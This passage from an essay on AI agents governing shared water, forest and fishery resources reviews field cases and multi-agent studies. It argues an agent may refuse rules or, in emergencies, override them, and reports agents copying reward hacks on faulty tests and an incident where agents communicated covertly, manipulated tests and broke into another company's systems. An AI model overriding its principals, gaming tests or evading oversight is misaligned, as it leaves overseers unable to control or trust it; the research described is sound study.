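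Such effects can still be predicted. The labour figures above are already a crude model of them, and the two-farmer game implies that a pesticide could break up an agreement about planting dates. To fill in such a model, though, an agent needs evidence from earlier interventions of the same kind. There are now scores of Nepalese cases for concrete dams, but no comparable record for AI agents that control canal gates.

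Such an agent could easily have the same effect as a concrete dam. If it finds leaks early, times the flow so that less silt settles, and opens the gates without a guard, each improvement also reduces the work that head-end farmers need from tail-end farmers. As long as the agent guarantees the tail-end farmers' share, they may be better off than ever. But their position then depends on the agent's settings, and if the head-end farmers later persuade the association to change those settings, the tail-end farmers can no longer respond by withholding work that the head-end farmers need.

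The village could replace the lost bargaining power with a formal right. It could require the tail-end farmers' consent for any change to the agent's instructions, or allow them to switch the gates back to the old rotation. A formal right is weaker than being needed to rebuild the dam, so the village would need to test it before a dry year, for instance by having the tail-end farmers switch the gates back once each season. Before installing an agent, the farmers could list what each group can now refuse to do, and ask whether anybody would still mind if they refused afterwards.

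## When local rules exclude people or fail to protect the resource

Tail-end farmers in Nepal could insist on a share of the water because the farmers upstream needed their labour. Many people who depend on a shared resource have no such bargaining power, and some have no vote either, so local rules can work against them for decades. The rules can also fail to protect the resource, for instance when a village controls only part of an aquifer or keeps to a catch limit that suited a larger stock of fish. An agent that follows such rules contributes to the harm.

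### What an agent can do about a harmful rule

An agent that thinks a rule is harmful has several options short of overriding it, and they leave the community with different amounts of control.

| Response | What the agent does | What the community can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Carries out the rule and tells the users what harm it does | Keep the rule or change it |
| Refusal | Openly declines to carry out the rule | Carry it out without the agent |
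| Appeal | Takes the matter to a court, regulator or other body with authority over the users | Argue its side before that body |
| Override | Acts against the rule | Object afterwards |

A rule that is merely inefficient justifies a warning. One test of whether a rule does something worse is whether compensation would settle the complaint. If a wheat farmer loses two tonnes of grain in a dry week, two tonnes of grain would settle it. But if a woman's neighbours close the forest where she gathers fuel, and keep her out of the meeting where they decide to do so, she could receive free firewood and still object that she had no say. The test is rough because poor people may accept small payments for serious wrongs.

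When a rule wrongs somebody in this way, the agent has grounds to refuse to take part. It also has grounds to appeal if the people harmed can't get a hearing in the local meeting or live outside the community. Overriding the rule needs a stronger justification, because the agent may have misjudged the rule's effects, and a mistaken override usually does more damage than a mistaken refusal. The narrow exception for emergencies could justify an override to prevent an imminent and irreversible loss.

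An agent's refusal can amount to an override if the village has dismissed its guards and removed the hand-operated gates, so villages have another reason to keep a way of running the gates without the agent.

### Forests closed to the women who use them

In 1998 and 1999 the economist Bina Agarwal visited 87 community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Many had helped their forests recover. In semi-arid parts of India, young trees covered badly degraded land within five to seven years of protection. But Agarwal (2001), in *The Hidden Side Of Group Behaviour*, shows that women bore much of the burden of this protection, because they gather the firewood most households cook with. Of the 80 groups whose forests had firewood, 45 banned people from collecting it. Twenty-one never opened the forest, and the other 24 opened it for a few days a year.

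At some protected sites in Gujarat and West Bengal, the time needed to collect a headload of firewood rose from one or two hours to four or five. If 100 households each need three headloads a week, and each load takes three hours longer, the closure adds 900 hours of work a week. An agent that judged the closure by tree cover in satellite images would call it a success and miss the extra work.

Women had little part in making these rules. They usually made up less than 10% of the members of the groups that India's villages run jointly with the government. Eight of the 22 Indian states for which Agarwal had information allowed only one member per household, which in practice meant the male head. Many women who could attend meetings told her that the men did not listen to them.

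The bans were probably stricter than necessary to protect the forests. Agarwal cites an estimate that some villages in Gujarat had many times the forest they needed for fuel, and thinks people could safely have taken more even if the estimate is too high. The bans were also hard to enforce. In one Indian village, women accounted for 70–80% of reported offenders between 1951 and 1991. Male patrols overlooked illegal cuttings that women noticed, because women knew the forest better. In a village in Gujarat, the committee agreed to open the forest for a few days a year only after women had argued with the guard so persistently that he threatened to resign.

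A warning might therefore help. An agent could measure how much dead wood falls each year, ask the women how far they now walk, and show the committee that partly opening the forest would make its rule easier to enforce. A warning is less likely to work under elite capture, where a small group has taken over the benefits of a common resource. In the Indian state of Orissa, several all-male youth clubs closed the local forest, sold wood and other produce from it, and in many cases spent the money on a religious festival or a clubhouse. Such a club already knows whom the closure harms, so it would learn little from a warning.

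Suppose a committee tells its monitoring agent to report women who pick up fallen twigs. The agent has good grounds to refuse, because the women need the fuel to cook, had no say in the ban, and do the forest little harm. The ban would be hard to justify to them under Raz's test, which asks whether a rule helps people act on their own reasons. The agent should tell the committee that it refuses and go on reporting people who cut down trees. If it secretly left the women out of its reports, it would be overriding the rule, and the committee would not know to send a human guard instead.

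Appeals to the state have a mixed record. Many Indian states now require forest committees to include women, but Agarwal found that male members sometimes chose the women without asking them, and some women in Nepal did not know they were on a committee. *Unpacking 'gender' in joint forest management*, which draws on 85 interviews in two Indian states, also finds that many constraints keep women from participating actively despite these provisions. The states themselves had also written the rule that allowed only one member per household, so an agent that appealed to a forest department might be complaining to the body that caused the exclusion.

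### Equal work for unequal water

Exclusion is often harder to see on a canal, because everyone is a member and everyone gets some water. *Inequality of access in irrigation systems of the mid-hills of Nepal* (Pariyar, Lovett and Snell, 2017) surveyed 199 households on three canals, one run by farmers, one by the government and one by both together. Across the three, households at the head of the canal irrigated for an average of 2,017 hours a year, compared with 491 at the tail. Households at the head were also the most likely to have unpaid water fees (42.5%, compared with 30.4% at the tail).

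Households with small farms gave 23.5 days of maintenance work a year for each irrigated hectare, while those with large farms gave 3.6. This gap is largely due to farm size. Large farms averaged 0.82 irrigated hectares and small ones 0.18, so both kinds of household worked roughly three or four days a year, as one would expect if every household owed about the same labour regardless of its land. Such a rule breaks Ostrom's principle that those who receive more water should contribute more.

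Dalits, whom the Hindu caste system historically treated as untouchable, gave almost twice as much labour per hectare as other households. They spent about as many days at meetings as the others, around three a year, so their disadvantage does not come simply from missing meetings. Once Pariyar and colleagues accounted for the size and position of each farm, caste no longer clearly predicted access to water. Discrimination may still contribute to unequal access, since it helps explain why Dalits own so little good land, but a fairer roster could correct only part of that inequality.

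If labour duties are unequal, the agent should first warn the association. It could publish each household's hours of water beside its days of work and propose that the association set labour by area. If head-end farmers take more water than the rules allow, the agent can help tail-end farmers just by enforcing the rules on everyone. It would have grounds to refuse an order from the association to cut off Dalit farms because of their caste, or to fine tail-end farmers while excusing head-end farmers.

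Handing the canal to an outside manager may not help, because the complaints about large farmers dominating decisions and using irrigation for political gain were about the government-run canal.

### How lobster territories conserve and exclude

Lobster fishers in Maine need a state licence, but for generations the fishers of each harbour have also defended their own territory. The anthropologist James Acheson (1972) argued that these territorial rules matter because they control access to the lobsters and have ecological effects. If an outsider ignores a warning, someone may cut the lines to his traps, which is illegal and leaves the traps lost on the seabed.

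Closing fishing grounds to outsiders shuts people out, but it also lets local fishers keep the lobsters they conserve, so the two effects are hard to separate. Bangor Daily News' *Avoiding lobster wars* (2009) reports that on Monhegan, an island where only residents may fish the surrounding waters, each may set 300 traps, compared with a state limit of 800. Suppose a dozen islanders cut back from 800 traps to 300 each, taking 6,000 traps out of the water. If anyone could fish there, eight mainland boats at the state limit would put 6,400 back, and the islanders would have given up lobsters for nothing.

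According to Acheson, fishing was more profitable on Monhegan and on Swans Island, which has a similar arrangement, than elsewhere in the state, partly because fewer traps cost less to run. In a 1975 study, *The Lobster Fiefs*, he compared harbours that defended firm boundaries with harbours whose territories overlapped. The firmly defended areas had fewer boats for their size, and their fishers caught more and larger lobsters. His book *Capturing the Commons* partly credits the industry's own rules for catches that were stable for decades and then reached record highs. Warmer water and the loss of cod, which eat young lobsters, probably also helped.

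Even careful fishers from the mainland have no right to set a trap off Monhegan. Defending territory can also be dangerous and expensive. The Brown Political Review describes a dispute among 15 lobstermen that caused about $350,000 in lost and damaged gear, or about $23,000 each. When mainland boats moved into Monhegan's waters in 1995, both sides lost traps and an island boat sank mysteriously, according to the Gulf of Maine Times.

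Excluding outsiders is not wrong in itself, since a group can hardly limit fishing unless it knows who may fish. It is harder to defend if the outsiders have nowhere else to go, or if nobody can ever join. A newcomer who can move to the island, or fish from another harbour, has a weaker complaint than a village woman with no other source of fuel. An agent could therefore watch the boundary and tell a boat's crew that they have crossed it. It should refuse to help someone find and cut an intruder's traps, because cutting them destroys property and invites retaliation, and the agent may have identified the wrong boat.

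Monhegan's fishers eventually appealed to the state, which in 1998 gave them exclusive rights within two miles of the island. Swans Island had won a similar zone in 1984. An earlier work also titled *Capturing the Commons* explains that the islanders accepted much stricter conservation rules than the rest of the state, and state wardens agreed to enforce those rules and keep others out. Outsiders were still excluded, but the public got stricter conservation in return, and the islanders no longer needed knives to enforce the exclusion.

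### An aquifer that nobody governed as a whole

A community can treat its members fairly and still take water from people next door. Landowners along the Mojave River in southern California could pump almost as much water as they liked for use on their own land. In *City of Barstow v. Mojave Water Agency* (2000), the California Supreme Court described how wells upstream had lowered the water table there, so more of each storm's flow soaked into the ground and less reached the city of Barstow downstream. Between 1964 and 1990 the water table fell by 30 feet.

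An attempt to divide the water began in 1966 and failed. In 1990 Barstow and a water company sued the users upstream, and a committee of lawyers and engineers spent two years negotiating a plan. Each sizeable user received a free allowance based on what it had pumped between 1986 and 1990, which favoured those who had pumped the most. Anyone who exceeded their allowance had to pay for replacement water. The allowances shrank over time, and users could sell them. More than 200 parties signed, and a court made the plan final in 1996.

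The market covered only part of the aquifer, so Ayres, Meng and Plantinga (2019), in *Do Environmental Markets Improve on Open Access?*, could compare farmland with formal rights just inside the boundary to farmland without them just outside. The land inside was worth 3.2 times as much. In the late 1970s, the gap was much smaller and could have been due to chance. The researchers estimated the total net benefit to farms and towns at $422–481 million, compared with about $40 million to set the system up.

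Land prices reflect owners' gains but would not show farm workers' losses, and farm revenue in the area did fall after the change. Ayres and Bruno (2025), in *Do Water Markets Drive Ownership Consolidation?*, found that the users who sold all their rights over 25 years of trading were smaller farms on average, though they received about the same price as everyone else. The boundary problem also reappeared on a smaller scale. Landowners above the part of the aquifer that was not covered drilled more wells once their neighbours had to cut back, presumably because some of the saved water flowed towards their land.

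Agreement was slow in the Mojave even though the benefits were worth ten times the setup cost, and most other basins did worse. Ayres, Edwards and Libecap (*How Transaction Costs Obstruct Collective Action*, 2018) counted 445 groundwater basins in California. Landowners could pump without restraint in 309 of them, another 105 had only weak plans, and users had formal rights in the other 31. Agreement was least likely in large basins with many different kinds of users, and some people opposed limits because they did well without them. An agent could make it cheaper to work out the hydrology, but the users would still have to decide who cuts back.

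Several farmers in the Mojave refused to sign the agreement. The trial court imposed the plan on them anyway because it thought everyone should share the shortage fairly. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that a court could not do this without considering the farmers' existing legal rights to water, though it left the agreement in force among those who had signed. An agent that controls the pumps has even less standing to impose a plan than a judge who had heard months of evidence. However, the ruling concerns California property law, and that law may have given the farmers too strong a claim.

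Over-pumping can also do permanent damage by compacting the ground, so that it holds less water, or by drawing in seawater near the coast. This changes the break-even calculation for an override. If the local rule leads to the same ruin as a failed override, the agent loses nothing by trying, and the formula justifies an override however likely it is to fail. That conclusion depends on the agent's forecast of ruin, which is a reason for somebody else to check the forecast before the agent acts on it. In the Mojave there was plenty of time to check, because the water table was falling by about 14 inches a year.

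An appeal is the natural response when the harm falls outside the community, because upstream users have little reason to vote for cuts that benefit people downstream. California's 2014 groundwater law is a useful model because it requires users of over-pumped aquifers to adopt a plan but lets them work out much of its content. An agent that serves an upstream farm may have to keep its owner's figures confidential, but it can still urge the owner to disclose them. If a court or regulator asks for the figures, the agent should refuse to supply false ones.

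### Rules that suited an earlier time

In the Mojave, the right to pump freely caused little trouble while the natural supply met demand. Demand overtook supply in the mid-1950s, and by 1990 the basin had about 235,000 people, more than ten times as many as in 1950, but the rule had not changed.

Maine's lobster fishery is a recent example. In 2023 the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, through which the coastal states manage shared stocks, agreed to raise the minimum legal size by a sixteenth of an inch if surveys found that the number of young lobsters had fallen by 35%. The increase would let more lobsters breed before anyone caught them. The surveys soon showed a fall of 39%. The commission postponed the change twice, and in January 2025 Maine withdrew its support after fishers protested that they would lose sales to Canada. The commission then repealed the increase. In October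 2025 its scientists reported that the stock had shrunk by about a third since 2018 and that overfishing was taking place.

The commission had agreed on its response in advance, as the invented fishing village could, but the fishers' opposition defeated that response as soon as it applied. The repeal would have ended an agent's authority to enforce the larger size. The agent should then have gone back to enforcing the old size and warned the fishers what to expect. The stock was still large by historical standards, so there was time to reconsider, and the worry about Canadian competition concerned a real cost that a biological model could leave out. Future fishers have no vote, so the case for an appeal would be stronger if the decline continued and current fishers kept voting against any limit.

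Informal rules change too, although not always in response to the state of the resource. Cardoso (2020) found that a sharp rise in the number of licence holders had changed the lobster territories near Bar Harbor, whose fishers lost much of the bay they had traditionally controlled. The new boundaries reflect which fishers could hold which areas, and may not suit the lobsters any better than the old ones did. An agent that sees a rule changing should check why before assuming that the community has adapted to the resource.

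### What happened when Nepal took over its forests

A strong reply from defenders of local rules is that outsiders have long used such failures to justify takeovers. Nepal is a good test because the failure there was real. The Rana family ruled the country for about a century, until 1951, and granted large tracts of forest to relatives and supporters. In 1957 a new government nationalised private forests, partly to break this elite's hold. But the state also claimed forests that villagers had managed under their own rules.

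In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom named Nepal among the countries where nationalising forests had disastrous effects. Forests where access had previously been restricted became open to everyone. Governments issued detailed regulations but employed too few foresters to enforce them, and villagers who had once limited their own cutting no longer had the authority to stop others.

The damage may have been smaller than this account implies. In the 1980s T. B. S. Mahat and colleagues traced the history of forests in two hill districts and found that farmers had cleared much of the land long before 1957, often encouraged by a state that wanted to tax it. In remote villages, which officials seldom visited, people could carry on much as before. Still, in neither account did nationalisation save the forests.

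The takeover took decades to undo. The government began returning some forests to local control in 1978 and expanded the policy in 1993. By 2000, according to Agarwal, about 9,100 user groups managed 11.4% of the country's forest land. Older systems had typically let every resident use the forest, whereas the new groups gave rights to registered members. In seven groups in eastern Nepal, only 3.5% of the registered users were women. So the takeover and its reversal may have helped create the kind of exclusion that outsiders now cite.

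Overriding local control to improve efficiency can also go wrong. Chile made water rights tradable in the 1980s and often awarded them to large farming and mining companies. The Goethe-Institut's *The Tragedy of the Commons* describes how avocado plantations in the Petorca region grow fruit for export while some communities depend on water from tanker lorries. Drought is partly to blame, but the reform also weakened local control over who gets less water when it is scarce.

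This history is a good argument against sweeping remedies but a weaker one against any outside help, since Barstow needed a court and Monhegan needed the state. Nepal's government could have cancelled the Rana grants and left the village forests alone. Cheap sensors would let an AI agent monitor forests despite the shortage of foresters, but villagers who had lost control of a forest would still have less reason to replant it or put out its fires.

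An agent that appeals against a local rule should therefore ask for the smallest change that would end the wrong, and be suspicious of any remedy that gives more power to itself or its operator. If a committee has barred women from gathering twigs, for example, the agent could ask that the women be allowed to gather them and to vote at the meeting, and leave the village in control of the forest.

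## How AI agents and AI planners have performed with shared resources

Governments carried out the takeovers in Nepal and Chile, while the evidence on AI agents comes from simulations and online games. In some of these, agents use the resource themselves, as if each farm on the canal had its own agent. In others, an AI planner divides the resource among people.

### Five agents and a lake

Several of the simulations build on GovSim, which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced to test whether language models can share a resource without destroying it. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what the others caught and then talk. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.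 Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

Most of the 15 models emptied the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o, the best of them, kept it going for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs and harvested 55% of the sustainable maximum. These models are long out of date, so what helped the agents is more useful to know than how they scored. They overused the resource less when they could talk to each other, and most of their talk was negotiation. They also did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

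In one variation, four GPT-4o agents shared the resource for three months, which gave them a chance to settle on a norm. A fifth agent then joined, with no record of those months and an instruction to maximise its own profit. The resource survived in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 of 15 without the newcomer. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the average agent's total harvest nearly halved. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the others talked to it. Because the newcomer was told to pursue its own profit, the experiment is weak evidence about agents that break a norm to help the group.

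### Four households and a shared reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) removed communication between the agents and gave each one a goal that a real owner might well choose. Each of four agents manages one household's electricity. The household needs 10 kWh a night and has 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so the agent has to cover the remaining 2.75 kWh. It can draw on a reserve shared by all four, buy expensive power from the grid, or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand.

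The reserve has a capacity K of 60 kWh and starts half full. It refills by the same formula as the fish stock in the earlier fishery model, with growth rate r. It refills fastest when half full, at rK/4 a day. The four households together need 11 kWh a night, and the researchers varied r so that the fastest refill was above, equal to or below that amount.

Each agent was told to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. The agents were also told that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but they were not asked to protect it. They could see how full the reserve was, but not what each of the others had taken. Every run used four copies of one model and lasted 24 rounds, but the agents did not know the number of rounds.

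The table gives the average percentage by which the reserve fell short of the half-full level, over ten runs for each model.

| Fastest refill (kWh a day) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10.00 | 13.2 | 24.1 | 35.5 |
| 9.17 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 57.6 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet the households' needs, and overdrew it when it could not. In the harshest condition, the reserve was nearly empty by the end of 29 of the 30 runs. Each household would have needed to switch off only about half a kilowatt-hour a night for demand to match the refill.

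Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what ideal decision-makers would have done. A social planner who valued each round at 95% of the one before would have kept the reserve at or above half full in every condition. So would four selfish households that valued future rounds the same way. Selfish households that valued each round at 90% of the one before would have drained the reserve about as badly as Grok did. The agents therefore did worse than far-sighted selfish households would have. The Colombian villagers took less than self-interested people would be expected to, even before they had a rule.

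Over 24 rounds, though, draining the reserve may not have been much of a mistake. In the harshest condition, the GPT households together bought an average of 16.8 kWh from the grid, the Grok households 28.4 and the Gemini households 39.7. Keeping the reserve would have meant switching off about 44 kWh over the run, which is as bad as buying 22 kWh under the researchers' scoring. These figures leave out whatever the agents did switch off, and including it would make draining the reserve look worse. An empty reserve also does not refill by itself, so the households could have been short of as much as 264 kWh if the run had gone on for another 24 rounds.

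The experiment is weak evidence about AI agents in general because two of the three models are small, cheap versions, and the researchers told all three to look after themselves and gave them no way to agree on a limit. More reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but made no clear difference to the other two models. Still, many farm owners would give their agent much the same instruction. If every farm on a canal had an agent like these and no rotation restrained them, there would probably be enough water in wet years but not in dry ones.

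### Larger groups and copied strategies

A canal may serve dozens of farms. To study groups that large, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked each model for a complete strategy in advance instead of a decision every round. They told the model to be either collective-minded or selfish, and it described a strategy in words, then turned it into computer code that played the game.

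In one shared-resource game, a restrained player among n players takes 1/(2n) of the stock each round and a greedy one takes twice as much. The stock that remains, S′, then grows by 2S′(1 − S′/k), where k is the most the resource can hold. If everyone shows restraint, half of a full stock remains and grows back completely. If one player in a group of four is greedy, the stock recovers to 84% of its full size. If one player in a group of 64 is greedy, it recovers to more than 99%. One player's greed is therefore harder to notice in a large group, although the same proportion of greedy players does as much damage there as in a small one.

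Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude for their agent and tended to copy users whose agents earned more. They scored the results from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best. When agents played in groups of four, 56% of users ended up with collective-minded agents and the score was 91%. In groups of 64, only 19% did and the score was 15%. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective-minded agents, which earn so much that other users copy them. Large groups are nearly always mixed, and in mixed groups the selfish agents earn more.

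Farmers who chose their agents by results might therefore end up with selfish ones, even if nobody wanted that outcome. A village with a working rotation has defences that the simulated users lacked, because the simulation has no rules or conversation and its users care only about earnings. People can also read and test the strategies before use, because they are fixed code. Willis and colleagues recommend such tests to developers, and a farmers' association could require them before letting an agent open a gate.

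### Agents that make their own rules

Researchers supplied the taboos in the experiments on silly rules, but language models can also write their own rules. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a simulated fishery in which agents can give up some of their own payoff to punish each other, see how well others are doing, and propose and vote on a norm in plain language. The agents do not know the formula that links catches to future stocks, so they have to learn from experience.

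The researchers then took away the voting, the information about others' success, or both. With voting alone, the groups lasted an average of 27.1 of a possible 50 rounds. With only the information about others, they lasted 17.6 rounds, and with neither, 16.2. Voting alone worked especially well for agents that started out selfish, which lasted 38.2 rounds. Learning from successful neighbours can do harm, because the agent with the most fish this month may be the one ruining the fishery. The benefit of voting also depended heavily on the model. With voting alone, groups of GPT-4o agents lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups using the other models averaged 32.3.

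In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents much stronger powers. Five agents share GovSim's lake, and each needs 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game. They can write laws as short computer programs that limit catches, impose fines, move fish between accounts or expel a member. Software tests each proposed law on a copy of the game and previews its effects for the voters. A law that wins a majority applies in every later round.

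Rehm tested eight models on three versions of the lake, with 40 runs in each condition. The last two columns show how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Version | Sustainable catch by the end | Needed by five agents | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Strain | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal shortage | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

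Self-government seemed to help when there was enough fish, although the improvement is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. It made almost no difference when fish were scarce. In the fatal shortage, the lake could still feed four agents, so removing one early would have saved the rest. Across all three versions, 17% of the laws agents proposed were ones whose preview named an agent for removal, but fewer than 2% of those laws passed.

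Two changes each raised survival in the fatal shortage from 2.5% to 27.5%. When the agents could reason for longer, they passed more laws, and all 11 successful groups had removed members. When they started with a shared treasury of 100 units, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept everybody. That treasury could feed one agent for 14 rounds, so the groups could share it out instead of arguing about whom to remove. A village with a grain store might likewise find it easier to change its water rotation, because it could compensate the farmers who lose water.

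Rehm also let a single agent pass laws without a vote, which is a kind of override. Survival rose from 1 run in 40 to 6 (15%), but chance might explain the difference. The single agent also passed slightly fewer laws than the majority had, so the result does not isolate the effect of skipping the vote.

Support for a law depended heavily on how it appeared on the ballot. Rehm put two versions of a law removing a member to a vote. When the removal was immediate and the preview named the member, 8% of votes were in favour. When the removal was deferred to a later round, so that the preview showed nobody leaving, 55% were in favour. Most voters mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so confusion alone does not explain the difference. Deferred removals still won far more support when Rehm showed voters the full code.

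These voters were language models, and farmers may be more suspicious. But the result suggests a risk in letting agents draft proposals, because a harmful amendment might pass more easily if the harm comes later. A new rotation could look harmless in a normal year but leave the tail-end farms without water in a drought. An agent's proposals should therefore list what each farm would lose in both an average year and a bad one.

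### Cheating that spreads between agents

A group's rule also has to hold after someone first breaks it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how breaches spread among AI agents that write software. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct answer could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

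When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats still cheated.

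Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Within three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at about 12%. In a separate test of the timing of warnings, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not say whether the cheat had succeeded, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted.

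In McGinnis's terms, most of these agents followed the rule in use instead of the rule on paper. Similarly, if the agents for farms on a canal can read the gate log, and one farm's overrun appears there as a normal delivery, the other agents might take it as permission to overrun too. If the agent at the gates skipped the millet farmer's turn to save the wheat, its override would appear in the same log. Marking the entry as an exception might not be enough to stop other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

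The figures for a canal would probably be lower, because Vaid's agents could not pass the test honestly, whereas a farmer who keeps to the rotation still gets water. The record also showed the agents how to cheat, which may explain some of the copying. Not all models copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. A village that allows farm agents on its canal would do well to test how each model reacts when a neighbour breaks the rules, since tests of one agent at a time would miss this copying.

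Agents can also develop conventions that work against the people who run them. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks, developed shared conventions and tried to manipulate the tests. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn more about how the tests worked. GovSim suggests that agents share a resource better when they can talk, but farmers who let their agents negotiate would want to be able to read the messages.

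### A planner trained on simulated people

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a planner to take people's reactions into account and tested it on real people.

In their game, four players depend on a pool of 200 units. Each round, a manager divides some or all of the pool among them, and each player decides how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40% and goes back into the pool, which can never hold more than 200. If the manager gives each player 50 units and everybody returns about 36, the pool refills and each player keeps about 14 a round. But if the manager always divides the pool equally, a player who returns one unit adds 1.4 to the pool and gets back only 0.35, so returning nothing leaves that player with more in the short run.

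The researchers compared the AI planner with three simple rules. The equal rule gives every player the same amount. The proportional rule divides the pool according to what each player returned in the previous round, and the mixed rule is halfway between the two. The proportional rule rewards generosity, but a player who returns nothing in one round gets nothing in the next, so they have nothing to return and can never rejoin.

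To train the planner, Koster and colleagues first recorded several hundred games that people played under simple rules, and trained neural networks to imitate those players. They then used games with the simulated players to train the planner, by trial and error, to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game. The finished planner managed 40 new groups of people, and each simple rule managed another 40. The last column of the table gives the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything.

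| Manager | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Players left at the end | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 5% | All four | About 0.1 |
| Mixed rule | 30% | All four | About 0.1 |
| Proportional rule | 60% | Never all four | Just under 0.4 |
| AI planner | 65% | All four in more than half of them | Just over 0.2 |

Players under the AI planner kept about 150% more in total than those under the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules. The planner had learned to share generously and roughly equally when the pool was full, and to be stricter when it was low. It cut off players who returned nothing, usually for only one to five rounds, then drew them back in with a generous offer. This resembles the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting institutions, although the researchers had given the planner only the goal of maximising the total.

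In a later experiment, 80 groups each played three games in a row, some with a retrained planner and some with the proportional rule. The players' total earnings rose from game to game under the planner and fell under the proportional rule. Players did not learn to exploit the planner, at least over three games.

This is good evidence that a planner can learn how people react and use that knowledge, but the planner learned those reactions within one game. The players had no rule of their own beforehand, so the planner could not crowd out any existing restraint. They could not talk, vote or punish each other, and they could take only what the manager gave them, whereas a farmer can open an irrigation gate at night. All the players were in Britain or the United States. Comparable training data would also be hard to collect. A village that irrigates for one season a year would need centuries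 to record several hundred seasons, and records from other villages might describe people who react differently.

Simulations built on weaker evidence can mislead a planner. In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) modelled the Amu Darya, a Central Asian river along which farmers decide each year how many fields to irrigate. The water they leave flows into a lake and sustains its fish. The researchers simulated the farmers in several ways, including with fixed rules, with language models playing the farmers, and with combinations of language models and game theory. These methods produced very different collective behaviour, so a planner trained on one set of simulated farmers might fail with another, and with real farmers. Koster and colleagues could check their simulated players against new groups of people in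 under an hour, but the same check on a real canal would put farmers' harvests at risk.

### What players thought of the planner

People may not want a planner even if it produces good results. Koster and colleagues gathered some evidence on this after studying the AI planner's behaviour and writing a simple rule to imitate it. The rule mixes equal and proportional shares, with a weight of (R/200)²² on equal shares, where R is the size of the pool. When the pool is full, everyone gets the same. The weight on equal shares falls to about 32% at 190 units, 10% at 180 and close to zero at 150. Excluded players return only when the pool is nearly full, because their share would otherwise be too small to make a difference.

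In the first comparison, this rule earned players about as much as the AI planner did and divided the earnings more equally. The researchers then retrained the planner on the new games and compared the two again, with 80 groups each. The planner now earned players somewhat more, but the simple rule still divided the earnings more equally. The players clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and more of them wanted to play under it again.

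The comparison was not quite fair, because the players knew more about the simple rule. The researchers explained how the rule would divide the pool, but told players under the AI planner only that it aimed to let everyone earn as much as possible. The players may have disliked the lack of an explanation more than the planner itself. But many AI systems are hard to explain, so a village could face the same problem. The researchers also did not ask whether players would have preferred to set the rule themselves, as a village could.

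The simple rule is perhaps the most useful result for a community that wants to keep control. An AI system found a good policy, and people turned it into a rule they could explain in a few sentences. Similarly, an agent might search thousands of possible schedules for a village's rotation and offer the spring meeting a few short rules that capture most of the gain. The farmers could then vote on a rule they understood and could enforce without the agent.

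### A test that would set a local rule against a better outcome

None of these experiments had an AI agent choose between following a working rule that people had made and breaking it to increase their total welfare. Koster's planner came closest to serving total welfare, but it had no local rule to break. A direct test would need groups of people who already share a resource and have had time to make their own rules.

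Groups of eight farmers could play ten rounds of a canal game, talking, agreeing on turns and setting fines. An agent would then join each group. It would be able to calculate an allocation that raises the total by about 16%, the same gain as in the fishery example. The researchers would randomly assign each group to one of five conditions.

| Condition | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Follow | Applies the group's rule |
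| Override | Departs from the rule whenever it calculates a higher total |
| Override and compensate | Does the same, but pays the losers out of the gain |
| Propose | Applies the rule, suggests the better allocation and lets the group vote |
| No agent | Is absent, and the group goes on as before |

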